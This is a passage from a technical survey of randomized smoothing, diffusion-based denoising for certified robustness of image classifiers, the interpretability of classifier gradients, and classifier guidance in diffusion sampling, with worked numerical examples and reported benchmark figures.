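Salman and colleagues proved this from the formula with ε. For a direction u of length 1, the slope of f̂_σ along u is E[(ε·u) f(x + ε)]/σ². The values of f lie between 0 and 1, and if f̂_σ(x) = p, they average p over the noise. The slope is then largest when f equals 1 wherever ε·u is greatest and 0 elsewhere, so that the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to u. This largest slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Since φ is the derivative of Φ, the slope of Φ⁻¹(f̂_σ) is exactly 1/σ in this worst case and smaller in every other.

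When an image moves by a distance r, Φ⁻¹ of the winning class's probability falls by at most r/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's rises by at most r/σ. The two values therefore cannot meet before r reaches σ/2 times their initial gap, which is the certified radius.

At σ = 0.5, raising a class from 1% to 50% in a smoothed classifier requires a move of at least 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16. An ordinary network may need far less. The need for larger, more visible changes does not by itself explain why a smoothed classifier has aligned gradients, because the property limits the gradient's length but not its direction. The gradient could still look like static. The images in the experiment also moved up to 40, about 34 times the minimum in this example. And the proof requires outputs between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the averaged logits that Kaur and colleagues maximised.

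### Training on noise and averaging over it

Unlike the ordinary network, the smoothed ResNet-50 had a base trained on noisy photographs and used gradients averaged over noisy copies. Kaur and colleagues always changed these two things together. In their comparison of noise levels, σ = 0 was the ordinary network without averaging, and they did not smooth a network trained only on clean photographs.

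The experiment varied the number of noisy copies averaged per step from 1 to 75. Using more than 20 made no large difference, and with a single copy the pictures were only a little less developed (a terrier had fewer ears than it had with more copies). With one copy, each step follows the base network's gradient at a single noisy image, so training on noise probably accounts for much of the result. But the noise changes from step to step, so the ascent still averages over it. Over 300 steps, a gradient component that is the same at every step adds up 300-fold, while an independent random component grows only about 17-fold.

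A method for explaining classifiers provides better evidence on averaging alone. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) noticed that the gradients of ordinary networks look noisy when displayed, and suspected that the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. To check, they moved a photograph along a line so short that its two ends looked identical and the network classified every image on it correctly. The derivatives with respect to one pixel's colours still changed considerably. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph should remove such fluctuations, and it made the displayed gradients of an Inception network (another standard ImageNet classifier) visibly clearer. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

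Smilkov and colleagues also tried training on noisy images, for both handwritten digits and ImageNet. Training on noise and averaging gradients over noise each made the gradients cleaner, and combining the two looked best. The image-synthesis experiment lacks this comparison, but Smilkov and colleagues only displayed the gradients and did not follow them to synthesize images. They also judged the results by eye, as that experiment did.

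In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) measured how SmoothGrad averaging affects the share of a gradient's length that lies along the data manifold, using networks trained only to classify well. For one of their six data sets, they generated images of digits with a generative network, so they knew the 10-dimensional manifold containing the images exactly. A random vector would have about 10% of its length along this manifold. The ordinary gradient had 31%, and an adversarially trained network's gradient had 68%. The SmoothGrad average had a larger share than the ordinary gradient on all six data sets, although the manifold had to be estimated for photographs and medical scans.

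They also tested whether this share matches what people see. In all 580 comparisons between the part of a gradient along the surface and the part perpendicular to it, participants found the part along the surface better aligned with perception. When participants compared whole gradient images of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger share in 315 of 458 cases. So averaging makes an ordinary network's gradient easier for people to interpret.

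It still leaves some noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of this noise to copies whose pixel values fall outside the valid range. A pixel at 0.9, with σ = 0.2, exceeds the maximum of 1 in 31% of draws. A network trained on clean photographs was not trained on such inputs, and its gradients there can be arbitrary. Gaussian augmentation adds these inputs to training, unless the trainer clips the noisy values.

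On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) found that training on noise without averaging gave less noisy gradients than ordinary training, but that the gradients, when displayed, looked much worse than those of adversarially trained networks. The smoothed network of Kaur and colleagues seemed comparable to an adversarially trained one. Averaging could explain the difference, but so could the task, since many steps of gradient ascent can produce a recognisable object even when each gradient looks poor.

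| Training images | Gradient without averaging | Gradient averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Grainy images when followed (Kaur and colleagues) | Clearer when displayed (Smilkov and colleagues), larger share along the data manifold (Bordt and colleagues) |
| Noisy | Clearer when displayed (Smilkov and colleagues) | Clearest when displayed (Smilkov and colleagues), recognisable objects when followed (Kaur and colleagues) |

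None of these tests followed an ordinary network's averaged gradient for hundreds of steps. Such a network may well be unable to classify noisy copies of an image at noise level 0.5. If so, their gradients would contain little information about the target class, and averaging more of them would not help. The result at a lower noise level is hard to predict.

### An average of posteriors is not a posterior

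It would be convenient if smoothing an ideal classifier gave another ideal classifier. Suppose the base network has learned the posterior p_σ(y|x) perfectly. Adding noise of level σ twice is the same as adding noise of level √2σ once, so one might expect the smoothed classifier to be the posterior at √2σ, and its gradient to be a difference of two scores at that level. It is not. The posterior at √2σ is

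p_{√2σ}(y|x) = E[ p_σ(y|x + ε) p_σ(x + ε) ] / E[ p_σ(x + ε) ].

The posterior at √2σ is also an average of p_σ(y|x + ε) over noisy copies, but it gives more weight to copies that are more probable as noisy data, while smoothing weights all draws of the noise equally. In the example with clean values +1 and −1, σ = 0.5 and x = 0.2, the smoothed classifier gives +1 a probability of 0.64, and the posterior at √2σ gives it 0.69.

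The gradient of a smoothed ideal classifier still has a meaning, and it is simplest if one averages log-probabilities. Applying the posterior-gradient identity to each noisy copy gives

∇ E[ log p_σ(t|x + ε) ] = E[ D_σ(x + ε, t) − D_σ(x + ε) ]/σ².

In words, one adds noise to the image, denoises it once as a member of class t and once without a label, subtracts the second result from the first, and averages the differences over many draws. This is an average of score differences at noisy images like those the base network was trained on, and it should add features of class t. However, these differences are not the scores of any single noisy density, so the ascent does not climb the log-posterior at any one noise level.

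### Logits and the part that training leaves open

Kaur and colleagues maximised the target class's logit rather than its log-probability. They also tried the cross-entropy loss of the smoothed network, as Santurkar and colleagues had done with their adversarially trained network, but maximising the logit gave images that looked more like the target class. This is awkward for the theory, because cross-entropy training does not determine the logits.

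Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the number can be different for every image. An ideal classifier's logits are therefore

ℓ_y(x) = log p_σ(y|x) + c(x),

where c can be any function. In the two-value example, the logits 4x and −4x give the correct posterior. Subtracting 10x from both gives −6x and −14x, with the same probabilities and the same loss, but now raising the logit of class +1 moves x toward −1. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 paper by Srinivas and Fleuret, which showed that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

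If c(x) were log p_σ(x), the gradient of each logit would be the class-conditional score, and following it would lead toward probable images of the class. This would explain why the logits worked better, but the loss does not push c toward log p_σ(x). The overlapping dishes also suggest that the logits of the smoothed ResNet-50 were not close to such a log-density. Still, c could contain some information about natural images without being a log-density, and this information might come from the design of the network or the course of training.

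There are also more mundane explanations. The cross-entropy of the smoothed network is −log E[f(x + ε)], and its estimated gradient weights each noisy copy by the probability the network gives the target class on that copy. If that probability is 0.1 for one copy and 0.001 for the other 19, the first copy gets 84% of the weight, so drawing 20 copies is hardly better than drawing one. Averaging logits weights all copies equally. But a single copy per step gave fairly good images with logits, so the weighting probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The step size also differed, at 2.0 for cross-entropy and 0.7 for logits.

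### Adversarially trained base networks

The same distinction between the logarithm of an average and the average of logarithms matters for attacking smoothed classifiers. To fool one, Salman and colleagues search for a nearby image x′ that maximises

−log E[ f(x′ + ε) ],

where f is the probability of the correct class. A similar-looking objective, E[−log f(x′ + ε)], had given ineffective attacks. If f is 0.9 for one noisy copy and 0.001 for another, the average of the two is 0.45 and its negative logarithm is 0.80, while the average of the two negative logarithms is 3.5. One very bad copy dominates the second figure, even though the smoothed classifier is still close to an even split. For making pictures the preference was reversed, since an averaged logit is an average of log-probabilities plus the average of c.

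Salman and colleagues used their attack for training, in a method they call SmoothAdv that combines adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation. For each training image, they look for a nearby image that raises the smoothed classifier's loss, add Gaussian noise to it, and train the base network on the result. This increased certified robustness considerably. On ImageNet, the share of photographs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%, and the share with a radius of at least 2 rose from 19% to 28%. Attacking the base network instead of the smoothed one gave smaller improvements.

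Kaur and colleagues generated images with SmoothAdv networks at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1 and saw no large difference in quality from networks trained with noise alone. They used the network trained with noise alone for their main experiments to show that aligned gradients can arise without adversarial training. The comparison suggests that greater certified robustness does not necessarily produce better-looking gradients, although a modest difference would be hard to detect by eye.

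Srinivas and colleagues later ran the closest test that uses a metric, comparing input gradients with a diffusion model's score. What they call "randomized smoothing" is Gaussian augmentation, since they train the network on noisy images but do not average over noise when they take the gradient. The increase in similarity they found therefore supports the view that training on noise matters even without this averaging. Their ImageNet measurements cover only adversarially trained networks, so they do not test the smoothed ResNet-50.

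Srinivas and colleagues also used logits, so their result has the same gap. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they compared the sum of all ten logit gradients with the score of images in general. The formula for the logits makes this sum equal to ten times the gradient of c plus the sum of the ten posterior gradients. Its similarity to the score therefore depends partly on c, which the posterior-gradient identity does not constrain.

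## Diffusion denoising in front of an ordinary classifier

The ResNet-50 in the image-synthesis experiment needed special training because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy photographs. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser D in front of an unchanged pretrained classifier f. The base classifier is then f(D(x)), and smoothing takes a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image, as before.

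The guarantee that Cohen and colleagues proved holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, however good the denoiser is. A poor denoiser makes the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input agree less, which shrinks the certified radius, but it cannot make a certificate false. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not whatever an attacker added. Earlier defences used denoisers to remove the attack itself, and stronger attacks soon broke those defences.

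Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses, the usual squared error and what they called the stability loss. The stability loss is the cross-entropy between f's output on the denoised image and the label f gives to the clean image. On CIFAR-10, it gave higher certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that receive the correct label with at least a given certified radius. On ImageNet, they trained with squared error first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss. A denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for the same network trained on noisy photographs. When they trained the denoiser on stand-in classifiers instead, without access to the classifier's internals, certified accuracy was 31%. Because this version does not need that access, they could also apply it to four commercial image-recognition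 services.

The squared-error denoiser gives a score, but the stability-trained one does not, because its loss is low for any output that f labels correctly, whether or not that output resembles the original.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser and trained nothing. The only technical difficulty is matching the two kinds of noise. At each of its steps, the diffusion model expects an input of the form

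z = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) n,

where n is noise with standard deviation 1 and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the steps get noisier. Dividing z by √ᾱ gives the clean image plus noise of variance (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. These models scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so noise of level σ on the usual scale from 0 to 1 has standard deviation 2σ for the model. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the step at which (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ = (2σ)². For σ = 0.25 this is the step with ᾱ = 0.8, and for σ = 0.5 the one with ᾱ = 0.5.
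2. Add noise of level σ to the photograph.
3. Convert the pixels to the model's scale and multiply them by √ᾱ.
4. Run the denoiser once, and convert its estimate of the clean image back to the usual scale.
5. Classify the result with the ordinary classifier.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, count the votes and compute the certified radius from them.

Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The table compares their certified accuracies, in per cent, with earlier results. Each entry uses whichever of three noise levels gives the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

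| Data set | Radius | Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49 | 33 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 37 | 14 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 29 | 6 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 19 | – | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 12 | – | 23.4 | 13.1 |
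| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61 | 56 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43 | 41 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 32 | 28 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 22 | 19 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

The diffusion denoiser helps most at small radii. At large radii, which need strong noise, methods that train the classifier to handle noise work better.

The methods in the comparison also use different classifiers. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a network with 305 million weights, pretrained on a larger collection of photographs, while most earlier results came from a ResNet-50. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had extra training data too. When they replaced it with one trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) later tested the diffusion denoiser with a ResNet-110, the network used for the custom-denoiser figures on CIFAR-10.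 In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, they report 45.2% at this radius, compared with 41% for the custom denoiser. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from better classifiers. This is still an advantage of the method, because anyone can insert a better classifier without retraining it on noise.

Carlini and colleagues also investigated why a diffusion model denoises better than a network trained for one noise level. They trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often an ordinary classifier labelled the denoised images correctly. At σ = 0.5, the accuracy was 60.1% after training at that level alone, 68.1% after training at three levels and 72.3% after training on the full range. The ideal denoiser at σ = 0.5 does not depend on any other noise level, so the network trained at that level alone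 must have fallen short of the ideal, and training at other levels evidently helps a network get closer to it.

### What the denoiser does to the gradient

Let f(x) now be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives to one class, and let x̂ = D_σ(x) be the denoised image. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(D_σ(x)) with respect to the noisy image is

∇D_σ(x)ᵀ ∇f(x̂),

the ordinary classifier's gradient at the denoised image, multiplied by the transposed Jacobian of the denoiser. For the ideal denoiser, the second-order form of Tweedie's formula turns this into

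Cov[x₀|x] ∇f(x̂) / σ².

The denoiser filters the gradient, keeping components in directions where the noisy image leaves the clean image uncertain and removing those in directions where the noisy image determines the clean image.

If clean images are Gaussian with variance v in some direction, the ideal denoiser multiplies deviations from the mean in that direction by v/(v + σ²), and it multiplies the classifier's gradient by the same factor. At σ = 0.5, a direction with variance 1 keeps 1/1.25 = 0.8 of its gradient, while a direction with variance 0.001 keeps 0.001/0.251, or about 0.004. If the ordinary classifier's gradient is 10 times as large in the low-variance direction, as can happen when a classifier depends on faint patterns that hardly vary between photographs, the filtered gradient is about 20 times smaller in that direction than in the high-variance one. For data near a smooth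 surface, this filtering is close to a projection onto the directions along the surface.

The pipeline inherits this filter from the score model. The filter depends on the noisy image and the noise level but not on any labels, so the ordinary classifier still determines which changes raise the probability of "truck". With a randomly initialised classifier, the filtered gradient would consist of plausible variations of the photograph, but nothing would make them look like a truck. Because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, a small step along the filtered gradient also never lowers the classifier's probability f(x̂) to first order, provided the step is applied to x̂ itself.

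The filter can, however, add visible structure that the classifier's own gradient lacks. If a classifier's output depends on a single pixel, its gradient is one bright dot, but the filtered gradient is a column of the covariance matrix, which is nonzero at every pixel that tends to vary with that one. If the pixel lies on the edge of a leaf, the filtered gradient may move the entire edge. A person could find such a gradient meaningful and wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned about leaves.

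This gradient differs from that of a classifier trained on noise, which is ideally the difference between the average clean image in a class and the average over all classes. A classifier trained on noise learns the labels and the statistics of natural images together, through a single loss. With a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, they come from two networks that may have been trained separately, and the result is only as good as the ordinary classifier's gradient in the directions the filter keeps.

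### Average image or average classification

The diffusion pipeline denoises the image and then classifies it. One could instead consider every clean image that might have produced x, classify each, and average the results:

G(x) = E[ f(x₀) | x ].

If f gives the correct class probabilities for clean images, G equals the noisy posterior p_σ(y|x). One-step denoising computes f(E[x₀|x]), which generally differs from that posterior.

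Suppose clean values are −1 or +1 with probability 49.5% each, and 0 with probability 1%. The values −1 and +1 belong to class A, and 0 belongs to class B. At x = 0 and σ = 0.5, the posterior probability of class A is 93%. But the average clean value given x is 0, so a classifier that is always right on clean data labels the average as B. Photographs could cause similar errors, because a classifier may associate the blur of a denoised image with fog, water or another class.

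The gradients also differ. The derivation that gave the covariance formula for labels applies to any function of the clean image, so

∇G(x) = Cov( f(x₀), x₀ | x ) / σ².

This equals the filtered gradient above when f is close to linear over the plausible clean images, but the two can be far apart otherwise. In the example with two equally likely clean values, +1 and −1, the average clean value at x = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 is 0.664. Given this average, a classifier with output (1 + z)/2 for an input z assigns +1 the correct posterior probability, 0.83, and the gradient through the denoiser is 1.12. Another classifier, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, assigns +1 a probability of 1, and its gradient is zero. Both classifiers are perfect on clean data and disagree only on inputs that clean data never contain. Averaging their outputs over the plausible clean values instead gives a probability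 of 0.83 and a gradient of 1.12 for both.

When the clean images given x follow a Gaussian, Stein's lemma makes the comparison simpler:

Cov( f(x₀), x₀ | x ) = Cov[x₀|x] E[ ∇f(x₀) | x ].

The same filter now acts on the classifier's gradient averaged over plausible clean images, instead of its gradient at the blurred average of those images. This resembles SmoothGrad, except that the gradients are taken at images that differ in the ways natural images do and have no added noise.

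A diffusion model can approximate G because its full reverse process, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, ideally draws a random clean image from p(x₀|x). *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) ran this process 40 times for each noisy copy, using 10 steps each time, and took a majority vote over the resulting labels. The vote shares estimate G for a classifier that outputs a single label, but the majority vote discards them, so each noisy copy contributes its most probable label to the outer vote rather than a posterior probability.

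Xiao and colleagues point out that one-step denoising outputs a fixed image for each noisy copy, not a sample from p(x₀|x). *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bounds the distance between this image and the mean of p(x₀|x) by a multiple of the denoiser's loss. The bound is loose because even a perfect denoiser has a positive loss.

### One step, many steps and many samples

Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were more accurate after one-step denoising than after a single run of the full reverse process, even though the full process produces sharper images. At σ = 1, one-step denoising gave blurred but mostly faithful images, while the full process added details that were not in the original and often turned the object into something else. They suggested that the fresh noise added at each step destroys information about the original.

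Sampling alone would produce much the same result. Suppose that 60% of the clean images that could have produced a noisy copy show a dog and 40% a cat. A single sample then shows a dog 60% of the time, however good the diffusion model is, while a majority vote over 40 samples picks the dog about 87% of the time. If every noisy copy of a photograph had these odds, the vote would raise the certified radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.13 to 0.56. As expected, Xiao and colleagues found that using more steps raised certified accuracy with the inner vote but lowered accuracy without it.

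The DensePure paper compares its method with its own run of the one-step method, using the same diffusion model and classifier for both. On ImageNet, DensePure raised certified accuracy from 74.0% to 77.8% at radius 0.5, from 59.8% to 67.0% at radius 1 and from 31.0% to 42.2% at radius 2. The paper attributes the improvement to sampling the posterior.

Sharper images could explain part of it, however. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which takes 18 steps without adding fresh noise and produces one image per noisy copy, without averaging. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on that data set alone, accuracy on denoised images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5 and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1. For a classifier pretrained on more photographs, it rose only from 50.8% to 54.0% at σ = 1. The classifier with less varied training gained more, which suggests that blurred averages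 are a problem partly because they differ from the images it was trained on.

Xiao and colleagues also analysed which inputs lead back to the right class, using a simpler rule that returns only the most probable clean image. A clean image x₀ beats another clean image x₀′ at the input x if

(x − x₀)·(x₀′ − x₀) < ½‖x₀′ − x₀‖² + σ² log( p(x₀)/p(x₀′) ).

With equal densities, the boundary lies halfway between x₀ and an image of another class. If the two are 10 apart and x₀ has 100 times the density, the boundary at σ = 0.5 moves by only 0.25 × 4.6/10 ≈ 0.12. The inputs for which x₀ has a higher posterior density than every image of another class form a convex region, and the union of these regions over all images of the right class contains the inputs that lead to that class. This union can extend much further than a ball around one image, but finding the largest ball inside it is typically intractable,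 so DensePure obtains its certificates from randomized smoothing.

### Counterfactual images made through a denoiser

A *counterfactual image* is a photograph changed just enough for a classifier to give it a different label. Adversarial examples fit this definition, but their changes look like static, so they explain little to a person. If the denoiser's filter makes an ordinary classifier's gradient meaningful, an attack computed through a denoiser should make changes that people recognise.

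*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) describes an attack on ordinary classifiers through a diffusion denoiser. They added noise to an image, denoised it over several steps, classified the result, and propagated the classifier's gradient back through the whole process to the original image. For face classifiers, the attack changed features such as the smile instead of adding static, although they had not modified the classifiers or trained them to be robust.

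This supports the filter explanation, but the method has a second stage in which the diffusion model repaints the regions that changed most, so some of the realism comes from the diffusion model. The same group's earlier method, *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), took the classifier's gradient at a generated clean image and applied it to the noisy image without passing it through the denoiser's Jacobian. It also produced recognisable changes, because the later denoising steps kept the image realistic. A convincing counterfactual therefore doesn't prove that the filtered gradient was meaningful by itself.

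ImageNet classifiers are a harder test. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) evaluated the classifier on the denoised estimate at each step of a diffusion process and used the resulting gradient as guidance. With ordinary classifiers, the process could reach high confidence through changes that had no visible meaning, so they combined the ordinary classifier's gradient with that of an adversarially trained one. Denoising alone was evidently not enough, either because the trained denoiser lets some meaningless directions through or because the ordinary classifier's gradient is uninformative even along the directions in which photographs vary.

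### Blur, altered content and retrained classifiers

Hedayatnia and colleagues compared 3,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with their denoised versions. The Euclidean distance between them and a measure of visual difference both grew steadily with σ. They identified the problem as *covariate shift*, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it receives. They traced this shift to misestimated noise, because the denoised image equals the clean one plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. Better estimation could remove only part of this error, since even the ideal denoiser returns an average rather than the original.

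One fix is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with their correct labels. For the Carlini group's CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data, this raised certified accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8% at radius 0.5 and from 26.1% to 36.4% at radius 1.

One reason to expect this to work well is that the average clean image given x, D_σ(x), contains everything the noisy image x reveals about the label. Suppose two noisy images x and x′ have the same ideal denoised image. Then (x − x′)·(D_σ(x) − D_σ(x′)) is zero. This product is also the average of (x − x′)ᵀ Cov[x₀|·] (x − x′)/σ² along the line from x′ to x. That quantity is never negative, so it must be zero all along the line, which means the clean image has no variance in the direction x − x′. All clean images therefore have the same component in that direction, so the difference between x and x′ is pure noise and both give the same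 posterior over clean images.

The blurred average therefore loses no information about the class, although an ordinary classifier may misclassify it. If a sufficiently flexible classifier f were trained with cross-entropy on ideally denoised images, f(D_σ(x)) would approach the noisy posterior p_σ(y|x). Its gradient should then approach the same difference of scores as the gradient of a classifier trained directly on noisy images, although, as noted earlier, accurate probabilities do not guarantee accurate gradients.

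Hedayatnia and colleagues made this training adversarial. For each training image, they drew Gaussian noise, changed the noise slightly to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 23.0% without further training, 42.8% after training on ordinary denoised images and 46.6% after adversarial training. On ImageNet, the figures at the same radius were 54%, 59% and 64%, measured on only 100 photographs. Because the noise is no longer Gaussian, this classifier need not approach the noisy posterior, even in the ideal case.

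DiffSmooth reduces the classifier's sensitivity to small errors in the denoised image. Zhang and colleagues denoise each noisy copy once, add several draws of weaker noise to the result, and average the probabilities from a classifier trained on noisy images. In effect, this replaces the unknown distribution of clean images given x with a round Gaussian centred on their average. The method is therefore a compromise between classifying the average image and averaging the classifier's probabilities over plausible clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 trained with Gaussian augmentation had a certified accuracy of 42.8% at radius 0.5. One-step denoising in front of an ordinary ResNet-110 gave 45.8%, and DiffSmooth with the noise-trained network gave 59.2%.

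The extra classifications take little time compared with the denoising. Zhang and colleagues measured 553 seconds for one-step denoising of 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph, and 11 seconds for classifying them with a ResNet-50. DensePure's 40 samples of 10 steps each require 400 runs of the denoiser per noisy copy. At the same speed, 10,000 copies would take about two and a half days. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the long running time and report useful results with 10 samples of 2 steps.

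DiffSmooth also proves that the reverse process very probably returns an image near the original, but at these noise levels the theorem is too weak to explain the results. Its bound on the distance between the two images is at least the length of the added noise plus about σ√d. For a 224×224 photograph at σ = 0.5, this is roughly 194 + 194 = 388, the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture.

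### Choosing the noise level for each image

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, use the fact that a single diffusion model covers every noise level. They smooth an image with the strongest noise first and accept the answer if one class gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise they try weaker noise, and they abstain if no level gives a majority. Images that remain recognisable under strong noise can receive a large radius, and others can still get a label at a weaker noise level.

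The certificate has to account for the levels the procedure skipped. Suppose it stops at σ = 0.25 with 99% of the votes for one class, which on its own would give a radius of 0.58. If the strongest wrong class had 30% of the votes at σ = 1, an attacker would have to move the image by at least 0.52 to give that class a majority there. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.52.

On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier that used only σ = 1 labelled 30.6% of photographs correctly. Combining three noise levels raised this to 69.0% and certified accuracy at radius 2 from 12.6% to 14.6%.

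The procedure fails when the classifier is confidently wrong under strong noise, because it then never tries a weaker level. Jeong and Shin attribute this error to denoisers that infer an object from its background. Classifying the average image could produce the same error without that bias. As noise grows, the ideal denoiser returns nearly the same average picture for every noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier gives that picture the same label. The vote is then almost unanimous, although each noisy copy contains very little information about the original image. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the possible clean images would give each class a probability close to its share of the data.

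To reduce this overconfidence, Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the diffusion model. When the classifier gives two denoised copies of an image the same wrong label, an added loss pushes the two predictions apart. This loss and another that rewards correct labels together raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5%, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 2 slightly, to 14.1%. Because the fine-tuned denoiser no longer minimises squared error alone, its correction is no longer exactly proportional to the score.

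### Attacks and tasks beyond classification

Without the vote and certificate of randomized smoothing, the evidence that denoising protects a classifier depends on which attacks researchers tried. Stronger evaluations, notably Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), measured lower empirical robustness than first claimed for cleaning images with diffusion models.

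*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2025) tested one-step denoising in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, on four tasks. It used a low and a high noise level and did not report certificates. For the smallest version of the network, denoising unattacked images at the high noise level lowered classification accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%, a score for outlining objects from 79.3 to 61.3, and a score for finding pictures of the same building from 84.5 to 62.0. Depth estimation degraded most, with errors up to 57% larger for the largest version. Tasks like these depend on exact edges and small details, which an average over plausible images blurs or removes. In one example, denoising removed a boat entirely, and the map of objects was empty.

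Low-noise denoising left performance on clean images almost unchanged but protected poorly against adversarial attacks. Accuracy was 46.3% against a standard gradient attack and 2.2% against one that also applied random transformations to the image, even though neither attack took the denoiser into account.

Belousov and colleagues also computed attacks through the denoiser, limiting the change in each pixel to 3/255. When the attack used high-noise denoising at every step, it hardly reduced accuracy, even against the network with no denoiser. These attacks use only the sign of each gradient component, so the denoiser could not have weakened them just by shrinking the whole gradient. The result would be expected if denoising removes the faint patterns that fool the network and leaves directions that need larger, visible changes. But each step also drew fresh noise, and gradients that vary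 randomly from step to step would weaken an attack too.

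## Classifier gradients that guide diffusion sampling

A diffusion model trained without labels generates images of every class. *Classifier guidance* steers it toward one class by adding the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for that class to the score at each noise level. The generated images follow the class's distribution only if this gradient equals the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score, so guidance is a practical test of what the classifier has learned about the data.

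### One guided step

Rearranging the posterior-gradient identity gives

∇ log p_σ(x|y) = ∇ log p_σ(x) + ∇ log p_σ(y|x).

The left-hand side is the score needed to generate images of class y. A diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a noise-conditional classifier supplies an estimate of the second. Let q_σ(y|x) be the classifier's probability for class y, and let s be the *guidance scale*, a factor that multiplies its gradient and equals 1 in the formula above. One deterministic step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ then works as follows:

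1. Run the denoiser on the noisy image x to get D_σ(x).
2. Run the classifier on x and compute the gradient ∇ log q_σ(y|x).
3. Combine them into a guided estimate of the clean image, D̂ = D_σ(x) + sσ² ∇ log q_σ(y|x).
4. Move the noisy image to x′ = D̂ + (σ′/σ)(x − D̂).

In the example with clean values +1 and −1, at x = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the denoiser returns 0.664 and the ideal classifier's gradient toward +1 is 1.34. With a guidance scale of 1, the guided estimate is 0.664 + 0.25 × 1.34 = 1, the only clean value in the class. A step to σ′ = 0.4 then moves x to 1 + 0.8 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.36. Without guidance, the step would move x to 0.29.

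Many samplers add fresh noise at each step, drawing x′ from a Gaussian with some mean μ and variance τ². To condition this draw on the label, one multiplies the Gaussian by q(y|x′). If the step is small, log q is nearly linear across the width of the Gaussian, so it is approximately a constant plus g·(x′ − μ), where g is its gradient at μ. Completing the square gives

−‖x′ − μ‖²/(2τ²) + g·(x′ − μ) = −‖x′ − μ − τ²g‖²/(2τ²) + constant.

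The guided draw therefore has the same variance as before and a mean of μ + τ²g, or μ + sτ²g at scale s.

### Why a larger scale is not exact sharpening

At each noise level, the guided score is the gradient of log[ p_σ(x) p_σ(y|x)^s ]. With s above 1, this density gives extra weight to images that the classifier confidently labels y. Drawing clean images from the sharpened data density, proportional to p(x) p(y|x)^s, would require the score of that density after noise is added. Guidance instead sharpens the density after adding noise, which gives a different result. The two densities agree at s = 1, where p_σ(x) p_σ(y|x) is the noisy density of the class, up to a constant.

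Suppose clean values follow a Gaussian with variance 1, and the probability of class y at a clean value x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). The class then has variance 1/2, and sharpening with scale s = 2 reduces it to 1/3. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the sharpened data gives variance 1.33, but the guided score at that noise level is the score of a Gaussian with variance 1.2. These differences accumulate over the noise levels. Even with exact scores and very small steps, at s = 2 the deterministic sampler ends with variance 0.25 instead of 1/3, and a sampler that adds fresh noise ends with 0.29. At s = 1, both samplers give exactly 1/2.

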